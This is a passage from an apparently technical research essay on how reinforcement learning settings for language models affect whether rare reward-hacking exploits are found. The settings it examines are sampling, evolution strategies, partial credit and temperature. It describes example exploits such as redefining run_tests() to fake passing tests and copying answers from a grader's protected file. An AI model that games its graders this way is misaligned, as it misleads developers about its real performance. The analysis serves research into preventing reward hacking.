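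In a second experiment, a small transformer learned to solve mazes, and MaxRL with 4 rollouts per maze beat a REINFORCE variant with 128. But the researchers first gave the model some supervised training so that it would solve some mazes at the start. No choice of weight would have helped a model that never succeeded. A developer who switches to such a method can also expect it to reinforce a rare exploit more strongly once one appears, because the formula uses only the reward.

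*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem. The goal was for models to fall back on a safe option, such as admitting that they don't know, when a task is too hard. A success earned 1, an error 0 and the fallback something in between. In a maze with an easily reached safe square worth 0.4, GRPO trained the model to choose that square every time within a few gradient steps. As in the three-action example, training favored a common option with a decent reward over a better one.

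They prove that the exact gradient of expected reward shrinks in proportion to whatever probability remains outside the dominant outcome. A model that falls back 99.9% of the time therefore has very little slope to climb out on. Their remedy is to maximize

$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\,\log(1-p_E)$$

where $p_S$ and $p_E$ are the probabilities of success and error, and $c$ is the value of the fallback. The first term drops without limit as success becomes rarer, like a wall at the edge of the landscape, and mathematicians call such a term a log barrier. (Unlike the barriers discussed so far, this one keeps training away from a bad region.) Under some technical assumptions, the exact gradient then stays clear of zero even when the model almost always falls back or almost always fails.

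The new objective worked in practice. With a fallback reward of 0.4, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model trained on plain expected reward ended up declining every mathematics problem in its training set. Under the new objective, it solved 21% and declined 58%. But the algorithm estimates the probabilities by counting outcomes in a group of rollouts, so a group in which every rollout falls back still produces no update. The method must therefore work by preventing total collapse while some rollouts still succeed.

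Agarwal and colleagues used a log barrier differently, adding the logarithm of every action's probability to the objective whether or not the action earned any reward. For tabular policies, this bounds training time by a polynomial in the number of states and actions. The term can raise the probability of an output that has never been sampled, but it treats all rare outputs alike. In a language model, every possible opening of a text counts as a state, so there are too many states for even a polynomial bound to be useful.

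### How noise can settle on the worse action

Sampling can also make training settle on the wrong action. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) compares plain softmax policy gradient with methods that move faster by correcting for the shape of the landscape. With exact gradients, the gap to the best policy shrinks exponentially under the faster methods, but only in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ updates under the plain one. With sampled gradients, the plain method still converges to the best action in probability, while the faster ones have a positive chance of settling permanently on a worse action.

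Natural policy gradient shows how this happens. In the sampled version, each draw raises the drawn action's logit by the learning rate times the action's reward divided by its probability. Suppose the learning rate is 1 and two actions, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, start out equally likely. If the first draw is the worse action, its probability jumps from 50% to 86%, and a second draw takes it to 95%. The chance of trying the better action falls so quickly that about 39% of runs never try it. With exact gradients, the better action's logit would gain 0.1 on the other at every step, so its probability would always approach 100%.

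The committal rate measures how fast an algorithm would approach certainty if it drew the same action forever. In plain policy gradient, the probability of the other actions falls roughly as $1/t$. The sum of $1/t$ is infinite, so the algorithm will eventually sample them again. If the probability falls exponentially, the sum is finite and the algorithm may never sample them again. Under fairly general conditions, an algorithm without outside information cannot both guarantee convergence to the best action and converge faster than $1/t$.

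The analysis assumes positive, noiseless rewards, and a baseline chosen with knowledge of the best reward avoids the trade-off. GRPO doesn't fit the example exactly, since a group with identical rewards produces no update. Still, the result shows that a run can have a good reward landscape and a nonzero chance of sampling the best output, yet lose that output because of a few unlucky early samples.

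### When the distinction is real

For a very rare exploit, flatness and sampling are mostly one obstacle, because both come from the same small probability. Inserting an example would show which part matters in practice. If a developer adds the exploit by hand to a group with 15 failures, and GRPO treats it like any other rollout, its advantage is 3.87. In the two-output example, its logit then rises by about 0.24 at a learning rate of 1. Fewer than 60 such groups would raise the exploit's probability from one in a million to even odds, although $J$ is just as flat at the start. (Correcting for how rarely the model writes the exploit itself would undo this by scaling the update back down.) Training lacked information about which output to reinforce, so it is fair to call this an exploration problem.

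The inserted example would matter much less in the three-action case, where the exploit already turns up in one group out of seven. The obstacle there is a more common answer with nearly the same reward. More rollouts would estimate the gradient more accurately, but training with the exact gradient still takes thousands of steps. This delay comes from the shape of the reward landscape, even though no barrier is involved.

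A training log can help distinguish the two situations. If it contains no exploits, the model had no examples of the loophole to learn from, though the landscape may also be flat. If rewarded exploits appear regularly but their share doesn't grow, a lack of samples can't be the whole explanation, and the next thing to check is how much reward the competing answers receive. The unmodified model that Lyu and colleagues trained is an intermediate case, because it sampled the loophole too rarely for the updates toward it to accumulate.

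## Does searching over weights instead of outputs find what sampling misses?

Policy-gradient training explores by sampling many outputs from one model, but it is also possible to sample many slightly different models. A small change to the weights shifts the probabilities of many outputs at once, so a nearby model may often write a text that the current model almost never writes. Evolution strategies, a family of methods from the 1970s, search this way, and researchers have recently used them to train language models with billions of weights.

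### How evolution strategies update a model

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, use a simple version. Each iteration makes $N$ copies of the model and adds different random noise to every weight of each copy. The noise is Gaussian, with a small standard deviation $\sigma$ (0.001 in the main experiment). Each copy answers the training questions and gets a score. The algorithm then moves the original weights toward the noise that scored well and away from the noise that scored badly:

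$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is the noise in copy $i$ before scaling by $\sigma$, and $Z_i$ is the copy's score, normalized like GRPO's advantage but across models instead of outputs. On average, the update climbs a smoothed version of expected reward:

$$J_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[J(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)\big]$$

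Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) point out in *Back to Basics* that the underlying estimator is REINFORCE, except that it samples weights instead of outputs.

The method therefore gets information about a loophole only when one of the perturbed copies uses it. As in GRPO, equal scores produce no update. If one copy in 30 finds an exploit and the other 29 all get the same lower score, its $Z$ is $\sqrt{29}$, or about 5.4. With the learning rate of 0.0005 that Qiu and colleagues used, the update moves the model's weights about 9% of the way to that copy's.

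### The average over nearby models

With policy gradients, the chance of finding an exploit depends on its probability under the current model. With evolution strategies it depends on the average over the neighbourhood:

$$\bar p = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[\pi_{\theta+\sigma\epsilon}(\text{exploit})\big]$$

In the coding example, suppose noise makes one copy ten times as likely to start another function and ten times as likely to name it `run_tests`. That copy writes the exploit once in 100 tries instead of once in 10,000. If one copy in 20 is like this and the others are unchanged, the average exploit rate is about six times the original.

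Noise can also make the exploit less likely, but when the exploit is rare, the increases raise its average probability more than the decreases lower it. Suppose the noise shifts the exploit's log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by a Gaussian amount with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. As long as the exploit stays rare, its average probability is about $p\,e^{s^2/2}$. With $s=1$, this is 1.6 times $p$. With $s=3$, an exploit that starts at one in a million averages about 80 in a million, and nearly all of that average comes from a few copies with large upward shifts.

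These figures assume that each copy samples its output. Qiu and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token, so each copy gives only one answer to each question, and an exploit counts only if it is that answer. If the exploit has a single competitor, its log-odds must rise above zero. When it starts at a probability of one in a million, this happens in only about 2 copies in a million with $s=3$, so greedy decoding removes most of the advantage. It can also miss exploits that ordinary sampling would find. With $s=1$, only about 2 copies in a million would output an exploit that starts at 1%, which GRPO would soon sample.

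Variety among the copies helps a little by itself. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* that one answer from each of $N$ different models is at least as likely to include a correct one as $N$ answers from a single model with the same average success rate. For example, if one copy in 30 writes the exploit half the time and the rest never do, one draw from each finds it with probability 50%, while 30 draws from a single model with the same average find it with probability 40%. This advantage applies to a fixed set of copies. Averaged over fresh draws of the noise, the chance of a hit is $1-(1-\bar p)^N$, where $\bar p$ is the average success rate over all possible copies, so for a given $N$ it depends only on that average.

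### The Countdown result

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can reach 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. All methods used the same number of graded training examples. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the seven models they tested, with GRPO results for groups of 8 and 30.

| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO (8 / 30) | Evolution strategies |
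| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 13.9 / 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 / 52.8 | 66.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 / 13.0 | 16.8 |

Even with the smallest model, GRPO should have had some correct answers to reinforce. At an accuracy of 0.1%, about 3% of groups of 30 contain at least one. The smallest model is therefore not a clear case of weight search finding what output sampling missed, although Qiu and colleagues explain it that way. They say reinforcement learning cannot find better actions in such a weak model, while noise in the weights may create a better model to continue from.

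The reward may also have made the first improvement easier. An example in the paper's appendix lists a total reward of 1.1, with format and answer each scored at 1.0, which suggests that the right format earned 0.1 even when the answer was wrong. This is weak evidence, because the response in that example solves a different puzzle from the one in the prompt. If so, a copy could gain reward by putting its answer in the required tags, and later copies could start from there. The climb from 0.1% to 14.4% may then have started with better formatting rather than correct answers. Format credit was presumably available to PPO and GRPO too, so it doesn't explain the gap between the methods.

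Much of the gap disappeared in a replication by Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, which used the same implementation of evolution strategies but a different implementation of GRPO. On Countdown, evolution strategies and GRPO reached 53.0% and 56.4% with Qwen-2.5-1.5B, and 15.2% and 37.6% with Llama-3.2-1B. GRPO was ahead in seven of eight comparisons across four tasks. Abdi and colleagues suggest that the GRPO implementation, its settings or the evaluation may explain the disagreement. GRPO's score on the 1.5B model was almost four times what Qiu and colleagues had reported, so I would not infer much about exploration from the original gap. However, Abdi and colleagues didn't test the 0.5B model, where the contrast was sharpest.

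Later comparisons suggest that evolution strategies have a different advantage, which appears when a model gets several attempts at a problem. In *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), from the same laboratory as the Countdown study, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics. On grade-school problems, evolution strategies usually overtook reinforcement learning once the model had more than two attempts. Ba and colleagues found that in 15 of 18 comparisons in their easier setting, models trained with GRPO did worse than before training at both 16 and 32 attempts, while evolution strategies raised the average. Both papers count correct answers, but if evolution strategies preserve rare correct answers because they narrow the output distribution less, they should also preserve rare exploits, which could then turn up in later training or in use.

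### A reward for short answers

Qiu and colleagues also report that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking. Their evidence is an experiment in which Qwen-2.5-7B learned to give short answers. The reward depended only on length:

$$R = -\,\big|\operatorname{len}(y) - \operatorname{len}(s)\big|$$

where $y$ is the model's answer and $s$ is the shortest correct one. Training used two prompts. One asked for 3 + 5, and the other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds. Each setting had four runs of 1,000 iterations, with 30 answers per prompt in each iteration.

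GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols when the penalty for drifting from the original model was 0 or 0.01. Larger penalties prevented this. Qiu and colleagues saw no hacking with evolution strategies, even though they used no such penalty. The two evolution strategies settings they report in detail had average rewards of 0.889 and 0.919 on a rescaled measure, compared with 0.911 for the best GRPO setting. The models trained with evolution strategies also stayed closer to the original model's output probabilities.

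This is weak evidence. Eight runs without a hack are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true hacking rate of up to about 31%. The reward also gives the same top score to "8" and any other single character, so a method that settles on "8" has not missed a higher-scoring exploit. The experiment therefore tests which of several equally rewarded answers each method reaches.

Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that sampling at every token gives GRPO more chances to draw a strange symbol that earns reward. The other is that evolution strategies reward a whole neighbourhood of models, and the models near a hacked solution usually score poorly. The use of greedy decoding with evolution strategies complicates both explanations, because an odd symbol then appears only if it becomes a model copy's first choice. Running evolution strategies with sampled answers would separate the effect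 of decoding from the effect of searching over weights. Abdi and colleagues repeated the Countdown comparison but not the one discussed here.

### The scoring bug in Qbert

An older result shows that evolution strategies can find exploits. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained networks with 1.7 million weights to play eight Atari games. Each iteration tried 798 perturbed networks and moved toward a weighted average of the best 50. In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms while avoiding enemies. One trained network completed the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. The game did not advance, the platforms started to blink, and the score rose to nearly a million.

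The network set off the bug in only some of its 30 evaluation games, which used the same weights but different starting conditions. It scored low in 22 of them, and the best run's average of 263,242 points is consistent with scores near a million in the other eight. The other two runs of the same algorithm averaged 16,673 and 5,137. Three runs of another evolution strategy all stayed below 13,000, so finding the bug seems to have been partly luck.

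A second solution exploited the game's rules rather than a bug. The player jumped off the pyramid when an enemy was close, and the enemy followed. The player lost a life but earned enough points to gain another, so the network repeated the cycle instead of finishing the level.

These networks always chose the action with the highest output, which is equivalent to greedy decoding, so greedy choice doesn't rule out exploits. An unreliable solution can also win, because a perturbed network needs only one high-scoring game to rank near the top. The study can't show that reinforcement learning would have missed the bug, partly because reinforcement learning on Atari sometimes caps rewards and these runs did not. Elsewhere, evolution strategies got stuck on poor ways to play. In Seaquest, for example, the submarine dived to the bottom and kept shooting until it ran out of oxygen.

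### How common are better models nearby?

In March 2026, Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured how often random noise improves a trained language model. They define solution density as the probability that a perturbed model beats the original's score $s(\theta)$ by at least a margin $m$:

$$\delta(m) = \Pr_{\epsilon}\big[s(\theta+\epsilon) \ge s(\theta) + m\big]$$

Across Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, improvements were denser around the weights of larger models. The paper compares them to needles in a haystack near small models and a thicket near large ones. Its method, RandOpt, tries up to 5,000 random perturbations of the weights, keeps the best 50 and takes a majority vote of their answers. RandOpt mostly matched or beat PPO and GRPO at equal training compute, although those methods gave only one answer per question.

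By this definition, any perturbed model with a higher score is an improvement, even if the score comes from a loophole. Many of the gains were shallow. RandOpt raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score to 86.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Of that gain, 19.0 points came from putting correct answers into the required format and 12.3 came from problems the model had previously got wrong.

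In an October 2026 reply, *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues question whether the weights matter at all. They reproduced the gains and then got similar ones from a frozen model. They gave each ensemble member a random bias on the output logits, one number per token in the vocabulary, and kept it fixed for every question. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 63.3% to 81.3%. Weight noise reached 74.7% with the same number of attempts and 80.7% with five times as many. Ordinary sampling with a majority vote reached 77.7%.

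Their explanation is that small weight changes act mainly by shifting the logits. A linear approximation of those shifts reproduced 89.7% of the changes in the most likely token. This suggests that searching over weights is more like searching over outputs than it first appears. But temperature sampling affects each token separately, while a fixed bias from a weight change can favour the same unusual token throughout an answer and across all questions, so its average score reflects a consistent tendency. The reply tests only one round of selection followed by voting, not repeated updates, so it doesn't undermine the Countdown result.

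Dufour and colleagues also give an example that comes close to an exploit. On a chemistry task that asks for the class of a reaction, weight noise and selection raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score to 24.9%, while ordinary sampling with a vote never exceeded 6.9%. But selection had mostly found models that used a crude shortcut, and the ensemble gave the most common class on 76% of the questions. Always giving that class would have scored 31.9%.

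### Why some behaviours are easy to hit

*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (November 2026) offers a reason why useful models lie so close. Gröger, Wen and Brbić trained a single vector for each layer of a model and added it to the model's internal state on every input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, matching a standard fine-tuning method that adjusts far more numbers. They conclude that the base model usually has the ability already and needs only a push in the right direction. If a wide enough range of pushes works, random noise can supply one by chance.

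They measured this range by rescaling and rotating the trained vectors for nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language, copying the input or applying an arbitrary letter cipher. They then tried 300 random weight perturbations per noise scale and checked whether the best ones still helped on new examples. The search succeeded for none of the model–behaviour pairs in the quarter with the narrowest ranges, and for 17% in the widest quarter. It did not find the three behaviours with the narrowest ranges in any model. On GSM8K, the search found better versions of 12 of the 18 models.

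For exploits, this suggests that width matters as well as base rate. A general tendency to tamper with tests might have a wide range, because many programs would express it and the model can already write them. An exploit that needs one exact string and isn't part of a broader habit looks more like the behaviours that random search missed. This is a guess, since none of the nine behaviours was an exploit. A developer could test it by feeding a known exploit to a few hundred perturbed copies of the model and comparing its average probability with its probability under the original. If the average is no higher, searching over weights is no better than sampling at finding that exploit.

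Where the average is much higher, a hybrid method could pass the exploit to the central model quickly. *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (Hao, Duan and colleagues, 2026) draws each rollout from a different perturbed copy, then uses a policy-gradient-style update to make the high-scoring rollouts more likely under a single central model. The update doesn't correct for how rarely the central model would write those rollouts, so with an ordinary grader, an exploit from one copy would act like an example that a developer inserted by hand. The paper's experiments reward agreement with the majority answer, so an exploit that only one copy wrote would earn nothing.

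## How much of the obstacle comes from sparse reward?

Whether training samples outputs or perturbs weights, an all-or-nothing grader gives it no information about a loophole until some attempt succeeds completely. This matters most for exploits that take several steps. Suppose a coding agent can get full marks by finding the file with the grader's expected answers, getting round its read protection, copying the answers into its program and disguising them from a check for copying. If the model takes each step 1% of the time once it has taken the earlier ones, the chance of all four is

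$$0.01^4 = 10^{-8}$$

or once in 100 million rollouts. The run of 2,048,000 rollouts considered earlier would have about a 2% chance of containing one.

Now suppose the grader gives a quarter of a point for each step. The first step appears in one rollout in 100, and GRPO reinforces it. Once nearly every rollout includes it, the second step also appears in one rollout in 100, and the same happens with the third and fourth. The model needs about 400 rollouts to see each new step for the first time, plus however many it takes to make each one common. The best policy is the same under both graders. No developer would reward these steps on purpose, though, so partial credit helps the model find an exploit only if the grader happens to reward the exploit's early steps.

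### The cost of grading only the finished answer

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves how large this difference can be in a simplified model. The model writes $N$ tokens, each chosen from $k$ options, and only one response to each prompt is correct. A fixed function turns the prompt, the text so far and a candidate token into a list of features, and the token's logit is a weighted sum of them. Training adjusts only these weights, which is like freezing every layer of a transformer except the last. The proofs also assume that some weight vector of length 1 gives every correct token a logit at least $\gamma$ higher than that of any other option.

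Let $\alpha$ be the probability of sampling the correct response. On prompts where this is a fair probability, a variant of REINFORCE can bring the error down to $\varepsilon$ with a number of graded responses of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. The length of the response doesn't appear in this formula, except through its effect on $\alpha$.

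The number of graded responses needed to reduce the error over all prompts depends on the likelihood quantile. If the prompts are ranked from lowest to highest by the base model's probability of giving the correct response, the likelihood quantile is the probability a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way up the ranking. If it is one in a million at 5%, then getting the overall error below 5% takes on the order of $10^6/\gamma^2$ graded responses, because the model must also learn some of the prompts in the bottom 5%.

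The number of samples needed stops growing at about $k^N$, the number of possible responses, because the algorithm can also guess at random. With four tokens and 100 options for each, that is 100 million, as in the example above, and every further token multiplies it by 100. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that in the worst case no algorithm limited to outcome rewards can do much better. More supervised training beforehand isn't an easy fix either, because in the worst case the data needed to raise the likelihood quantile above random guessing would already bring the error close to $\varepsilon$. They call this the base model barrier, but it refers to the number of samples needed, not to a dip in expected reward.

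### Grading every step

A process reward removes the exponent. In this version the grader confirms after each token whether the response is correct so far. If a complete response is wrong, the algorithm builds another one token at a time, drawing candidates for each position until the grader accepts one. The worst-case number of graded attempts is then of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(Nk + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

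With four tokens and 100 options, $Nk$ is 400. The base model now only needs a fair chance of choosing each next token after a correct beginning, instead of a fair chance of writing the whole response.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also ran a simulation with responses of 128 tokens and 32 options per token. After supervised training, the base model gave the correct response a probability below $10^{-12}$ for four of the 32 types of prompt. They trained it for 4,000 steps with 1,024 rollouts per step. Outcome reward didn't improve any of the four, while process reward raised their average. About 512,000 of the rollouts would have been for those prompts, so even at a probability of $10^{-12}$ the expected number of successes was less than one millionth. This simulation used ordinary policy-gradient sampling, without the token-by-token search.

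Their evidence from a real language model is weaker. They tested Qwen3-8B on 500 mathematics problems, before and after post-training. On the hardest problems, the likelihood quantile was zero both times, which they interpret as post-training failing to extend what the base model could do. But they sampled 64 answers per problem, and with zero successes in 64, the true success rate could still be as high as 4.6% at 95% confidence.

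Assuming one correct answer makes the theory overestimate how hard most exploits are to find. If ten of the 100 options would work at each of the four steps, random guessing succeeds once in 10,000 tries, not once in 100 million. The number of tries needed still grows exponentially with the number of steps, but by a factor of 10 per step instead of 100. A short exploit that can be written many ways, such as the redefined `run_tests()`, may take few tries to find even with an outcome reward. In a full network, training can also change the features, so the bound for frozen features may not apply.

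### Partial credit in language models

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) compared all-or-nothing reward with partial credit on two small tasks. In the first, the model had to produce a particular movie quote, and partial credit depended on how many characters would have to change for the output to match. In the second, the model had to solve a single competition mathematics problem, and another language model gave partial credit for five intermediate steps. The table gives the percentage of exact successes.

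| Task and model | Before training | All-or-nothing reward | Partial credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quote, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48 | 10.0 | 48.8 |
| Quote, Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31 | 0.71 | 7.0 |
| Quote, Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.9 | 10.2 | 92.2 |
| Mathematics, same model trained to avoid the answer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the table's results, partial credit made rare successes much easier to learn from but didn't produce unseen ones. The models that improved had started with success rates of 0.3% to 4%, which a training run would sample regularly. None of the models that started at zero ever reached an exact success. These results support a narrower claim than Clay and colleagues' conclusion that partial credit can teach behaviours with almost no support in the base model.

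The last row also shows how learning from partial credit can stall. That model's average reward climbed to about 0.6 without a single correct answer. The grader gave exactly 0.6 for completing all five steps with a wrong final answer. It gave the same score for 118, which a specific slip at the end produces instead of the correct 117. The model had apparently got all the partial credit available and stopped improving.

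Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, provide better evidence that partial credit can lead to outputs no one had seen the model produce. They invented a programming language based on a puzzle game about sorting robots, so that the model's training data could not have contained solutions. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test problems in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. GRPO made no progress when it rewarded only programs that passed every test.

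They then rewarded the share of tests passed. The model began to improve, but progress levelled off after about 100 steps with almost no complete solutions. When they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps and then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The partial credit had apparently made complete solutions just common enough for the all-or-nothing reward to reinforce them. The same procedure failed on a harder family, where the model never passed every test.

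Sampling a success isn't always enough for a model to learn from it. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) identifies problems on which the model produced correct rollouts during training but still succeeded less than 10% of the time at the end.

### Step scores that depend on a final success

Some methods score individual steps without any new information from the grader. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested whether these methods help a model that never succeeds. The task was to find a path from the center of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint. On the hard version, with ten branches of ten nodes, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct produced no correct answers.

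They compared four methods. Dr. GRPO used only the final reward. VinePPO scored each step by how much it changed the success rate of fresh rollouts from that point, and Progress Rewards did the same with rollouts from a different model, called the prover. The fourth rewarded the model for getting at least one of several attempts right, which should encourage variety. All four ended with a success rate of zero, although the two that scored steps ran for about five times as long as the others. All four worked on a small graph with three branches of three nodes, where the base model started with a success rate of about 20%.

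VinePPO fails because it scores a step by how much the step raises the success rate of sampled rollouts. If no rollout succeeds from either before or after the step, the score is zero. VinePPO therefore needs some rollouts to succeed before it can assign credit to individual steps, whereas a grader that recognises a correct first step can reward it without a final success.

Progress Rewards provided a denser signal. Prakash and Buvanesh tried provers that solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs, and these gave nonzero scores to roughly 50% and 60% of steps. The model still learned nothing useful, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. The researchers suspect that the provers were too different from the model being trained. A step that a strong prover can build on may not help a weaker model, so a dense reward can still favor steps that the weaker model can't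 use.

### Easier problems as stepping stones

Changing the training data was the remedy that worked. Prakash and Buvanesh used easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes, for half of the training problems. They kept Dr. GRPO unchanged and rewarded only the correct path. The model then solved about 85% of the hard graphs. A model trained only on the five-by-five graphs solved about 65% of the hard ones. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from skills learned on the easier graphs, such as following a branch to its end and then backtracking. Those skills would have made success on the hard graphs common enough to reinforce.

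Some kinds of easy problem did not have this effect. When the added graphs had only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and then answer. When the branches were only two nodes long, it learned to look up the answer directly in the list of connections. In both cases the average training reward stayed near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half and none of the hard half. Combining all three kinds of easier graph with the hard ones worked, so the researchers didn't have to pick the right kind in advance. The experiment covers one small model and one type of puzzle, with five rollouts per problem.

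Sun and colleagues found a similar contrast in their puzzle language. Training first on one family of problems led to near-complete success on the target family, but training first on another family of similar difficulty did not. The helpful family, like the target, involved recognising patterns in a sequence of colors, while the other involved treating the colors as binary numbers.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, explain theoretically why such mixtures work. They study a small transformer that can already perform single operations and has to learn to chain them, with a reward only for the correct final state. Beyond a critical chain length, the gradient at the start of training is exponentially small. But when the training set also contains shorter chains, progress on each length makes the next one learnable. Learning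 is steady if the lengths increase gradually, but large gaps between them make it stall for long periods and then jump. The proofs assume that performing the operations in the wrong order almost never gives the right final state, so the theory excludes loopholes.

### A path to a loophole

None of these experiments was designed to teach a model an exploit, so applying their results to loopholes is an inference, which assumes that policy gradients reinforce exploits and honest work alike. Suppose a program can pass a grader's ten tests by listing the ten expected outputs. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a program that lists only one of them gets nothing. If the grader gives credit for each test passed, that program gets a tenth of the reward, and the model can learn the exploit one output at a time.

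Easy-to-hack tasks could serve the same purpose as the five-by-five graphs. A model that learns to look for answer files where they are unprotected might then look for them where they are hidden, and so find the harder exploit. The closest evidence comes from supervised training. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, fine-tuning GPT-OSS models on one set of coding exploits made them use held-out exploits more often, but Qwen models did so only when the prompt explicitly asked them to hack. The graph experiments also suggest that a model may learn nothing from a very easy loophole except how to use that loophole.

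The one direct comparison here gives no evidence that partial credit speeds up hacking. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compares a reward for passing all tests with partial credit for the share passed, in a coding environment with a loophole. Models hacked slightly later with partial credit, but the difference was not statistically significant, and final hacking rates were similar. The first hack came no later with partial credit, and the delay arose afterwards because the first 50 hacks had a smaller average advantage.

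This fits the mechanism if the loophole was already easy to sample and partial credit mainly raised the rewards of honest attempts. For example, a lone exploit in a group with 15 failures has an advantage of 3.87, which falls to 1.76 if five of the failures earn 0.2, five earn 0.5 and five earn 0.8. Partial credit may therefore slow the spread of an exploit that the model can already find, but help the model find one that has to be assembled in stages. Testing whether it helps with staged exploits would take a loophole with several steps, some of which earn reward on their own.

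Partial credit can also become a loophole. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that every added reward component gives the policy something new to exploit. Clay and colleagues penalized repeating early steps, because models often repeat them to collect partial credit. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that learned to write the same critique again and again. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

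## What do entropy, sampling temperature and the number of rollouts change?

Partial credit changes which outputs earn reward, but a developer can also leave the grader alone and change what the model samples. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, an entropy bonus in the objective favours spread-out probabilities, and more rollouts per prompt give a rare output more chances to appear. Researchers mostly use these settings to find rare correct answers. But the settings don't depend on why an output passes, so they should affect a rare exploit in much the same way.

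### How temperature changes the odds

The sampling temperature $T$ divides every logit before the softmax:

$$\pi_\theta^{T}(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a/T}}{\sum_b e^{z_b/T}}$$

Sampling at temperature $T$ raises the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities to the power $1/T$. Suppose an exploit needs a token with a probability of 1%, and the only alternative has 99%. At a temperature of 1.5, the ratio changes from 1/99 to $(1/99)^{1/1.5}$, or about 0.047, so the token's probability rises to about 4.5%. The table also shows what happens if the exploit needs three such tokens in a row.

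| Temperature | One token | Three in a row | Expected hits in 2,048,000 rollouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.14% | 3 in a billion | 0.006 |
| 1.0 | 1% | 1 in a million | 2 |
| 1.5 | 4.5% | 9 in 100,000 | 182 |

The same run would almost certainly miss this exploit at a sampling temperature of 0.7 and almost certainly find it at 1.5, based on the discovery odds calculated earlier.

The example is too kind to high temperatures, because it leaves out the rest of the program. If the program also has 100 routine tokens, each with a 1% chance of a slip, the chance of writing all of them correctly falls from 37% at a temperature of 1 to about 1% at 1.5. That cancels most of the 89-fold gain. With 200 routine tokens, the exploit would be rarer at 1.5 than at 1. (Many slips leave a program working, so this is a pessimistic calculation.)

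It also leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the most likely token has a probability of 98%, the exploit's token has 1%, and 100,000 other tokens share the last 1% equally. The exploit's token rises to 1.9% at a temperature of 1.2, but falls to 1.5% at a temperature of 1.5 and 0.3% at a temperature of 2. At a temperature of 1.5, the 100,000 other tokens together have 68% of the probability, and most of them would be nonsense at that point in a program.

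High temperatures also cause problems in training runs. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) warns that they produce nonsensical tokens and hallucinations. In *T1* (2025), training at a temperature of 1.0 or below often collapsed after a few steps and 1.2 worked better, but much higher values hurt performance. In *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (2025), Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems at a range of temperatures, and training was satisfactory only below 1.4. At 1.2, the three-token exploit in the table becomes about ten times as likely, which is a more realistic gain than 89-fold.

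### Tokens that truncation removes

Many samplers also truncate the distribution. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, and sets the probabilities of all the others to zero. With $p = 0.95$ and a most likely token at 99%, only that token is kept, so the 1% token has a probability of exactly zero.

In the coding example, the model has a 1% chance of starting another function after its solution. If the other 99% goes to ending the program, top-p sampling at 0.95 always ends it there, so the model can't produce the redefined `run_tests()`. It could become possible again only if rewards for other outputs changed the model's probabilities.

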